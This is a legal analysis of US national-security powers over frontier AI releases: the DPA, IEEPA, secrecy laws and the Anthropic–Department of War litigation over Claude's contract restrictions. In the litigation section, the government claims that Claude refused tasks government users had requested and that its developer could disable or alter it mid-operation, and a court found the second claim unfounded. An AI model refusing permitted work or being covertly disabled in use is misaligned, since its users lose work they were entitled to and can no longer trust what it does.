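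The litigation suggests that a duty to insure is not automatically unconstitutional when it burdens a protected right, but it sets no binding rule for AI. Many homeowners already had suitable cover, so the San José ordinance was cheap to obey and probably brought little new scrutiny of how people store their guns.

### When the weights are free

An insurance mandate can bind an American company that publishes model weights if the company has other income. OpenAI gave away gpt-oss, but it could have paid a premium from its ChatGPT revenue. A university or small start-up could not pay a large premium for a model that earns nothing, so the mandate would effectively ban its release. Shavell's 2005 article warns that financial requirements can keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

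The insurer would also lose most of its influence as soon as the developer published the model's weights. With a closed model, the insurer can require the developer to fix a filter or suspend an account, and threaten to cancel the policy. Once the weights are published, cancelling the policy doesn't stop people from using their copies. Liability policies usually last a year, but people may modify and use the files for many years, so the law would have to require long-term cover or one large premium in advance. The insurer would have to set that premium without knowing who the users will be.

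Legislators could instead require insurance from those who run the model. This could work for a bank or hospital that uses open weights, and its insurer could check how it set up the model. It would not work for an anonymous person who strips out the safeguards or a criminal who rents a server. A Chinese developer that publishes weights from abroad could ignore an American mandate.

The victims' own insurance is more useful against these users. A hospital network's cyber insurer can require the network to install software updates and keep backups, which work whichever model the attacker uses. That protection depends on insurers continuing to cover AI-assisted attacks, which is less certain as exclusions spread.

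Congress could also pay victims from a fund financed by a levy on AI chips or cloud computing. It created a similar fund for oil pollution, which draws on a tax on oil and can pay for a spill even when nobody knows who caused it. Such a fund could compensate the patient's family in the hospital case even if nobody identified the criminal or the model. But every buyer of computing would pay the levy at the same rate, so a developer would save nothing by testing its weights before publishing them.

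## Which national-security powers could compel testing or block a release?

Insurance and damages make a dangerous release more expensive, but the developer still decides whether to go ahead. National-security law lets the government give orders. Presidents have used it to ration aluminium, freeze foreign governments' money and keep bomb designs secret, often within days. Congress wrote the main statutes between 1950 and 1977 for factories, banks and weapons, and each applies only partly to AI.

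The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 grants the broadest of these powers, letting the President direct American industry for national defence. The other powers concern foreign dealings or secrets.

| Power | Demand information? | Compel supply? | Forbid a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Yes | Yes, most clearly for things a company already sells | Only through an untested use of its rationing power |
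| IEEPA | Yes, about dealings that involve a foreign interest | Unlikely | Only such dealings, and not those in "informational materials" |
| Foreign-adversary technology rules | Yes, about the dealings they cover | No | Probably for Chinese models, not for American ones |
| Classification | No | No | Only for information the government owns or controls |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | Only for inventions in a patent application |
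| Atomic Energy Act | No | No | Only for nuclear information |

### Orders for supply under the DPA

Congress passed the DPA to equip the armed forces for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the President give orders to companies, and Title VII includes a power to collect information. Under Title III, the government pays companies to expand production, which does not help stop a release.

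Title I orders take two main forms. The priorities power lets the government put its order ahead of a company's other orders and make a company accept the contract. The allocations power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was written after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act on that company. Rozenshtein considers the power to put government orders first well established, including for software, but regards compelled contracts and allocations as largely untested.

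The priorities power could give government testers access to a model. Suppose CAISI, Commerce's AI testing office, wants to test a closed model that is already on sale for two weeks. The government could place a priority order for access, arguing that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The developer would then have to serve the testers before its other customers.

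The same order is much weaker before release, when testing would be most useful. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless the department directs otherwise, so a developer could argue that it doesn't yet supply an unreleased model. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who reports that some agencies think they can force companies to supply products they don't normally make. Baker himself thinks Congress would have needed to authorize this clearly.

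Blocking a release is harder still, because a priority order only sets what a company must do first and leaves it free to serve everyone else afterwards. Only the allocations power resembles a ban, since Commerce's regulations let officials direct a company to stop making an item or to divert it to another use. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval, so that American hospitals could have them.

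That order made sense because two hospitals can't use the same mask. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. Model weights don't run out, and if a developer publishes them, the armed forces can have as many copies as they want. Government lawyers could argue that a military lead over other countries is scarce, but it is hard to describe a lead as a material.

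Computing power is scarce, so the President might instead order a developer to devote its data centres to defence work. This could delay a closed model by leaving too few chips to serve customers. A judge might see the order as a pretext if the government had no real use for the chips. The order also would not stop other people from running model weights they can access on their own machines.

A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The Act also allows up to a year in prison, which the company's executives would take more seriously.

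### The information power in section 705

Section 705 of the DPA is a better tool for finding out what a developer has built. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The information must help him carry out the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. PolicyRisk's summary, *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* (2026), adds that officials must define the purpose of an investigation and check that no federal agency already has adequate data.

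President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power on developers, in addition to calling for cloud companies to report on foreign customers. It told Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a model above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans and security, say who held the model's weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

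The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. It therefore applied to developers that owned their chips, even if no foreign customer was involved.

The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun collecting this information. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. No court had ruled on the reporting duty when President Trump ended it by revoking the order.

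A developer's best objection to Biden's reporting requirement would have been that Congress created section 705 of the Defense Production Act to study industrial capacity, and a standing duty to report safety tests looks more like regulation. Republicans had called Biden's use of the Act overreach. The government could reasonably have answered that armed forces that depend on commercial models need to know whether those models are reliable and whether someone could steal them. BIS has also used section 705 for years to make companies answer surveys about industries such as semiconductors. A President could order the reports again without asking Congress.

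Section 705 also poses less of a First Amendment problem than SB 53's public reports. The government can keep a company's answers confidential, so the company doesn't have to tell the public anything, though it could still object to having to give opinions about risk.

It is unclear whether section 705 could compel a new test. Biden's order called for the results of tests, and a company that hasn't run a test has none to report. Officials could argue that the power to inspect a company's "property" lets them run the model themselves. The wording allows that argument, but Congress was probably thinking of warehouses and account books. Section 705 would not authorize anyone to block a model's release, even if a test showed that the model was extremely dangerous.

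### When the DPA expires, and the plan to change it

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and in December 2025 set it to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), published in August, still gives that date. Yet Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October the administration was using the Act to fund energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

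The DPA now expires on 11 December 2026 because a stopgap spending law extended it. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the DPA's expiry clause. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the House cleared the law on 1 September and the President signed it that week.

Another short extension is likely. On 30 November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress hadn't yet passed one, though lawmakers expected a stopgap lasting until February or March. If that law leaves out the DPA, or comes late, the powers to give orders will lapse, as they did for some weeks in October and November 2025. But section 705, by its wording, lets the President demand information for two years after the Act ends.

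A few provisions never expire. One lets the government review foreign purchases of American companies. Another gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements at the government's request. Developers could perhaps use such an agreement to delay a dangerous capability together, which would ease the antitrust problem that an industry safety institute or mutual insurer faces. However, the agreement would bind only the companies that signed it.

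The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would also tighten Title I:

- The President could use Title I only for "necessary" orders, where the present law says "necessary or appropriate".
- He would need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.
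- Controls on a material's distribution in the civilian market would end after a year, with one possible extension of 180 days.
- The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that the emergency condition might limit Title I generally. But the bill places the condition in the subsection on civilian distribution, so it might not restrict an ordinary priority order. It would be a weak limit in any case, because Presidents can declare a national emergency at will and dozens are already in force. None of the changes would turn the DPA into a power to license AI models.

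### IEEPA needs a foreigner

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President a much clearer power to prohibit. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the President can regulate or ban dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President can also freeze such dealings during an investigation and demand records about them. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

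A President could easily describe foreign hackers as the threat. It is harder to find a foreign interest in a model when an American developer owns the weights and runs the model in Texas for American users. The government might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, and the Treasury Department reads "interest" broadly in its sanctions rules. But shareholders don't normally have a legal interest in each of a company's files.

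An IEEPA order would have a stronger foreign link if it targeted a developer's foreign customers. Harvard Law Review notes that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. An order that stopped a developer from serving people in named countries might therefore be easier to defend than the June letter to Anthropic, since it wouldn't depend on treating a chat as an export. But like the letter, it wouldn't justify cutting off American users.

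An open-weight release has foreign users from the first hour, which could give the government the foreign interest it needs to use IEEPA. But Congress made a large exception in the Berman Amendment, passed in 1988 and widened in 1994. It stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. The law lists examples such as publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, and applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

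In 2020, federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania used the amendment to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. They found that users' videos were informational materials, although the government said it was regulating business transactions and not the videos.

No court has decided whether model weights fall under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. A government lawyer would say that Congress listed things people read, watch or hear, whereas a computer runs the weights. A developer would answer that the list includes CD-ROMs, which often hold programs, and is only illustrative. Export law also gives the developer some support. Treasury's sanctions rules on Iran, for example, withhold the exemption from exports of software subject to the EAR, but published weights generally aren't subject to the EAR. If BIS ended that exclusion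 for published weights, it would also weaken their protection under IEEPA.

Treasury has usually limited the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction takes place. Finished weights meet that condition, but answers that a closed model hasn't yet generated may not.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in another way, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

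The ruling does little to protect a developer from a plain ban on dealings with foreigners, because IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting them. It would matter more if a President used IEEPA to make every American developer pass a safety test, on the theory that foreigners might later misuse a model. The statute doesn't mention licensing domestic products, and a court that didn't read "regulate" to include tariffs is unlikely to read it to include a testing regime.

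### Chinese weights on American computers

One set of rules under IEEPA does apply inside the United States. In 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which covers information technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. If the technology poses an unacceptable security risk, Commerce can restrict it or forbid Americans to buy, import, install or use it.

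In June 2024 Commerce used these rules to bar Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

An open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba seems to fit the same description. Commerce could try to stop American companies from building it into their products and American websites from hosting it. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies would probably obey, which would remove the model from much of the economy.

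IEEPA is an imperfect fit. It still requires a foreign interest, and a foreign company that gives its weights away under a permissive licence retains little interest in a copy on an American server. Commerce could argue that the company still holds the copyright. The Berman Amendment also covers imports, and Americans have their own right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before receiving communist propaganda by post.

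The Kaspersky ban also shows that a product is much easier to cut off when it needs regular updates. Commerce did not penalise people who kept the software, but it barred the company from updating it in the United States, so existing copies soon became less useful. Downloaded model weights are harder to cut off because they keep working without the developer's help.

The rules give the government almost no power over American models. As Harvard Law Review points out, Executive Order 13873 covers technology coming into the country and applies only if a foreign adversary is involved. A model that Meta or OpenAI trains in the United States has no foreign-adversary supplier. It is less clear whether the rules cover an American start-up that fine-tunes Chinese weights and publishes the result, since most of the model's weights would still come from China.

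### Can the government make a model secret?

The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 lets officials classify information if its release would damage national security, but only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. Officials therefore can't classify weights that a private company trained with private money.

A government contract could change that, because an agency that paid for a model or supplied secret data to train it could insist on secrecy. An agency could also classify its own test results, even for a private model. The developer might then learn that its model had failed a test but be unable to tell the public, or even most of its staff, what had gone wrong.

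The Invention Secrecy Act covers privately owned inventions. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can ask the patent office to order the invention kept secret for a year at a time. About 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the office put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests from his university and the press.

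A developer can avoid this Act by not applying for a patent. Companies usually protect their weights as trade secrets, and a list of learned numbers is an unlikely subject for a patent. A secrecy order could cover a new training method described in a patent application, but not a model that the developer posts online.

The Atomic Energy Act is far more severe. It controls "restricted data", which means all data on designing or making nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. This applies no matter who produced the data, so a physicist who works out a bomb design alone has created restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Attorney General can ask a court to block publication of restricted data.

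On that wording, a model could create restricted data by working out a weapon design, even if nobody had given it any secrets. Prosecutors could use the Act against someone who deliberately published the design. Applying the Act to the model's weights would go a step further, because the weights would contain only the ability to produce a design, not a readable copy of one. The Act doesn't cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, which also count as catastrophic risks under SB 53.

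### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has once persuaded a court to use the Atomic Energy Act against the press. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, arguing that parts of the article were restricted data.

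In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide and that building the bomb would take a large industrial effort, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously harm free speech, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. He also relied on a federal statute covering this kind of information.

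The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, the appeals court dismissed it without deciding whether Judge Warren was right, and the magazine published the article.

The *Progressive* case is the closest precedent for stopping a private party from publishing technical work, but it is a weak one because no higher court approved it. It still suggests how a judge might react to frightening evidence. The government could have a stronger case against a frontier model than it had against Morland's article, since a model that can guide a novice step by step does more than explain a principle. However, the government would lack the statute it relied on in *Progressive*, except for nuclear information. If a Chinese laboratory released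 a similar model during the lawsuit, the government would also face the problem that ended the *Progressive* case.

### Acting without a statute

If a President claimed that his duty to protect the country was enough alone to let him compel testing or block a release, the leading case against him would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike wouldn't cut off the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power.

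The original DPA contained a power to seize property, but the government admitted it hadn't met the Act's conditions and called one part of the procedure too slow. A President who blocked a model despite finding today's DPA too narrow to authorize it would be in a similar position.

Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. An order against a domestic open-weight release would fall into the uncertain category at best. The developer would try to place it in the weakest, arguing that Congress limited IEEPA to foreign interests and exempted informational materials even where such interests are involved.

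In the Pentagon Papers case, the lack of a statute mattered to several justices as well. Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White, whose votes the newspapers needed, believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country. They still refused to block publication, partly because Congress hadn't authorised courts to do so. Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

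### What the TikTok ruling adds

The Supreme Court was far more accommodating in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress had passed a law barring app stores and web hosts from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the law would silence its 170 million American users.

The Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and chose intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data did not depend on what the videos said. Much of the government's case was a prediction about what China might do, and the Court gave that prediction "substantial deference". The appeals court had held that the law would survive even strict scrutiny.

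The ruling would help the government defend a law on model weights in two ways. Officials often have to predict how people will misuse a new model, and they could ask courts for the same deference to those predictions. They could also argue that the law regulates what the weights do, regardless of the opinions a user might get the model to express.

But TikTok lost its challenge to an Act of Congress aimed at a company under a foreign adversary's control, and the app could have stayed online if ByteDance had sold it. The justices also stressed that their decision was narrow. An American developer has no foreign owner to remove, so it couldn't avoid a ban on its weights through a similar sale.

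### An order against an American open-weight release

Suppose an American company is about to publish the weights of a model that, in government tests, helped people with no training get most of the way to making a dangerous virus. No available model can do this. The President orders the company to withhold the weights for 90 days.

The government's strongest argument would be that the harm is grave and irreversible. Nobody can retrieve published weights, but the company can still publish after 90 days if the government is wrong. Government lawyers would add that the order targets the model's function, much as the ban in *Corley* targeted the function of a DVD program, and that the company remains free to publish papers about the model. They would cite *TikTok* to argue that the court should defer to the tests, and *Progressive* to show that at least one judge was willing to act before a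 catastrophe.

The company would do best to begin by arguing, under *Youngstown*, that Congress hasn't authorized the order. The DPA doesn't clearly allow it, IEEPA has the Berman exemption, and the secrecy laws don't cover a virus. This argument is strong because a judge could accept it without deciding whether weights are speech or whether the tests are right. The First Amendment argument is also good but depends more on the facts. The damage might be irreparable, but it wouldn't be immediate in Stewart's sense, since someone would still have to download the model, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. The company could also propose something narrower, such as removing the dangerous biological knowledge before release.

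Under current law, the company would probably win. A President could still gain time, because the company might obey the order while it sued, as Rozenshtein expects a developer to do with a disputed DPA order. Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days, though a judge who had just read the test results might hesitate to do so.

The result could be different if Congress first passed a narrow law. Such a law might allow a short hold on models that exceed a defined level of danger, require the government to go to court quickly, and exempt models no more capable than those already public. *Youngstown* would then support the President, and the time limit and court hearing would address much of the objection to prior restraint. Officials would still need to give the judge convincing evidence about the particular model, which they could try to obtain in advance through section 705.

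## What happens when security powers are turned on a domestic AI company?

Courts have ruled twice on national-security measures aimed at an American frontier developer, and both cases arose from the same contract dispute. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without two of the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government cut it off. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had broken the law. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel measure under a different statute.

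### The refused contract term

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his staff to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that surveillance laws were not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

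On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two procurement statutes and a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries.

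The threat to use the DPA later counted against the government in California. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that if Claude was essential to national security, it was hard to present its maker as a danger to national security. She also noted that Michael had e-mailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the determination, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from the annual defence law for 2011. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic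 PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Congress sent challenges under the 2018 Act to a single appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The President's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the § 3252 designation | The exclusion under § 4713 |
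| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who might act covertly | Anyone who might restrict what the product does, whatever the motive |
| Evidence against Anthropic | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for the Department's conclusion |
| Notice | Owed before the measures took effect | Enough if given promptly afterwards |
| Cause of the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
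| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims, and the court set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the statutes. Lin held that § 3252 concerns hacks and other covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about that statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But they read the 2018 Act more broadly. In their view, a company can "manipulate" a product with good intentions, and Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

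The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the forbidden acts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the list as a whole described deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats an open licensing term like hostile sabotage. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose.

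Henderson's argument about consequences is stronger. Almost every software licence restricts what a buyer may do, so the definition as the majority reads it leaves out very few suppliers. The Secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority made those findings easy to reach by letting him make "a clean break" without studying each use of Claude.

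The two courts also assessed the risk differently on similar facts. Michael had warned in the memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and that the Department tests each new version first. The majority replied that the Department would need new versions, which Anthropic would have trained. It added that Claude had already refused tasks that government users had requested. One refusal in Lin's record involved a public-health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

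Both courts discussed an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In the D.C. Circuit's view, the episode left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Department before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### Was it punishment for speech?

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for protected speech, even through a measure they could have taken for another reason. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about why the government had acted.

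Katsas relied on the sequence of events, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Department had given it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Department acted only after Anthropic's final refusal of the term. Katsas disapproved of Hegseth's abusive social media posts about the company, but found that even those were about the contract.

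Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same period. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the Department calling them a security risk. The private e-mails were cordial, and Amodei had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Officials began to talk of a supply-chain risk only after newspapers reported the dispute, and Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without that speech, and it could not.

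The judges were partly answering different questions. Katsas showed that general advocacy of AI safety had not provoked the Department. Lin was more concerned with Anthropic's public criticism during the negotiations. Katsas's timeline is weaker evidence on that point, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a criticism. Lin was also judging much broader measures. Losing confidence in a supplier is an obvious reason for a buyer to stop buying from it, but it does not explain why every civilian agency had to stop too, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude in its unrelated business.

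That difference affects the legal test, because courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own staff and contracts than when it regulates the public. Lin held that a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went beyond managing contracts, though she would also have ruled for Anthropic under the test that is more lenient toward the government. At the hearing, she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to say yes or no.

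### Notice and the chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to hear the case against it before the government takes away its standing to compete for public contracts. Judge Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that applied this rule to Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". She saw no urgency that would excuse denying an American supplier that chance to hear the case against it, and thought a short exchange could have corrected the Department's mistake about remote access to Claude.

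The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department had needed to act quickly. Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority held that because Anthropic's arguments had failed on reconsideration, the company could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

Due process is therefore a fairly weak constraint on the government in an emergency. A company may learn the reasons for a measure only after it has taken effect, and a court may excuse the delay if officials give those reasons later. The June export directive gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would help the government defend such a short deadline if it could show a real emergency and offered a hearing soon afterwards.

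### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

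In California, Lin had already suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed that order to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal was then paused at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticizes Lin's final decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

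For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling removes the legal basis for the wider bans but does not require anyone to buy Claude, and she accepted throughout that the Department could choose another supplier.

### What purchasing law cannot do

Neither statute could have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model. Section 3252 covers equipment for national-security systems, and § 4713 covers an agency's contracts and the subcontracts under them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June while the D.C. Circuit was still considering the exclusion, and the government needed an export order to force the model off the market. Purchasing law constrains a developer that publishes its weights even less, especially if the developer sells nothing to the government.

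Excluding subcontracts, the Department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $50 million per half-year, about 0.3% of the $16.3 billion that the company took in during the first half of 2026. But Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars, mainly because the full set of measures threatened its business with every agency and every defence contractor. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was the most coercive part of the campaign, but nobody defended it in court, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported it.

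A President worried about dangerous releases could use purchasing power more modestly, by buying only from developers that let CAISI test their models first. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help, because it let the Department exclude a supplier that had refused an essential term. But the term would have to concern what the government was buying. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made health charities adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of federal funds. Congress could decide what the money paid for, but could not use it to control the charities' speech elsewhere. A contract that required tests of the model being sold would therefore be safe, but one that made the developer promise not to publish a different model would be open to challenge if publishing weights is speech.

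The dispute also shows a risk of relying on executive power for safety. The government used a security statute to punish Anthropic for keeping two restrictions that were themselves safety measures. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. If it does, the public may hear less from the companies best placed to explain why a particular military use is unsafe.

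### Pressure without an order

Most of the federal government's influence over frontier releases in 2026 came from arrangements that developers were formally free to decline. One was the voluntary pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. Another was OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 later that month, reportedly at the government's request, while Fable 5 was still off the market.

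The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes the commitments as voluntary, so missing a deadline breaks no law.

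Requiring outside auditors would go further than SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. But the companies must hire auditors a month before anyone has to publish the standards the auditors would presumably apply. An early auditor may therefore have to work from the company's own policies, which SB 53 also relies on.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may make requests of a company, criticise it and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to obtain a restriction on speech that they could not lawfully impose. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unfit for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but it mentioned in its notices that it could recommend prosecution. One wholesaler, who was visited by a police officer asking what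 he had done about the list, stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship in practice, without a hearing or a judge. It did not rule out private consultations between officials and distributors about how to comply with the law.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, where the RAISE Act has since placed the state's AI office. The National Rifle Association alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. A unanimous Supreme Court let the association's suit go ahead even though some of the insurance programmes were illegal. Vullo could enforce the law against them, but she could not use that power to punish the association's views. An appeals court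 later held that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Courts applying these cases weigh four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

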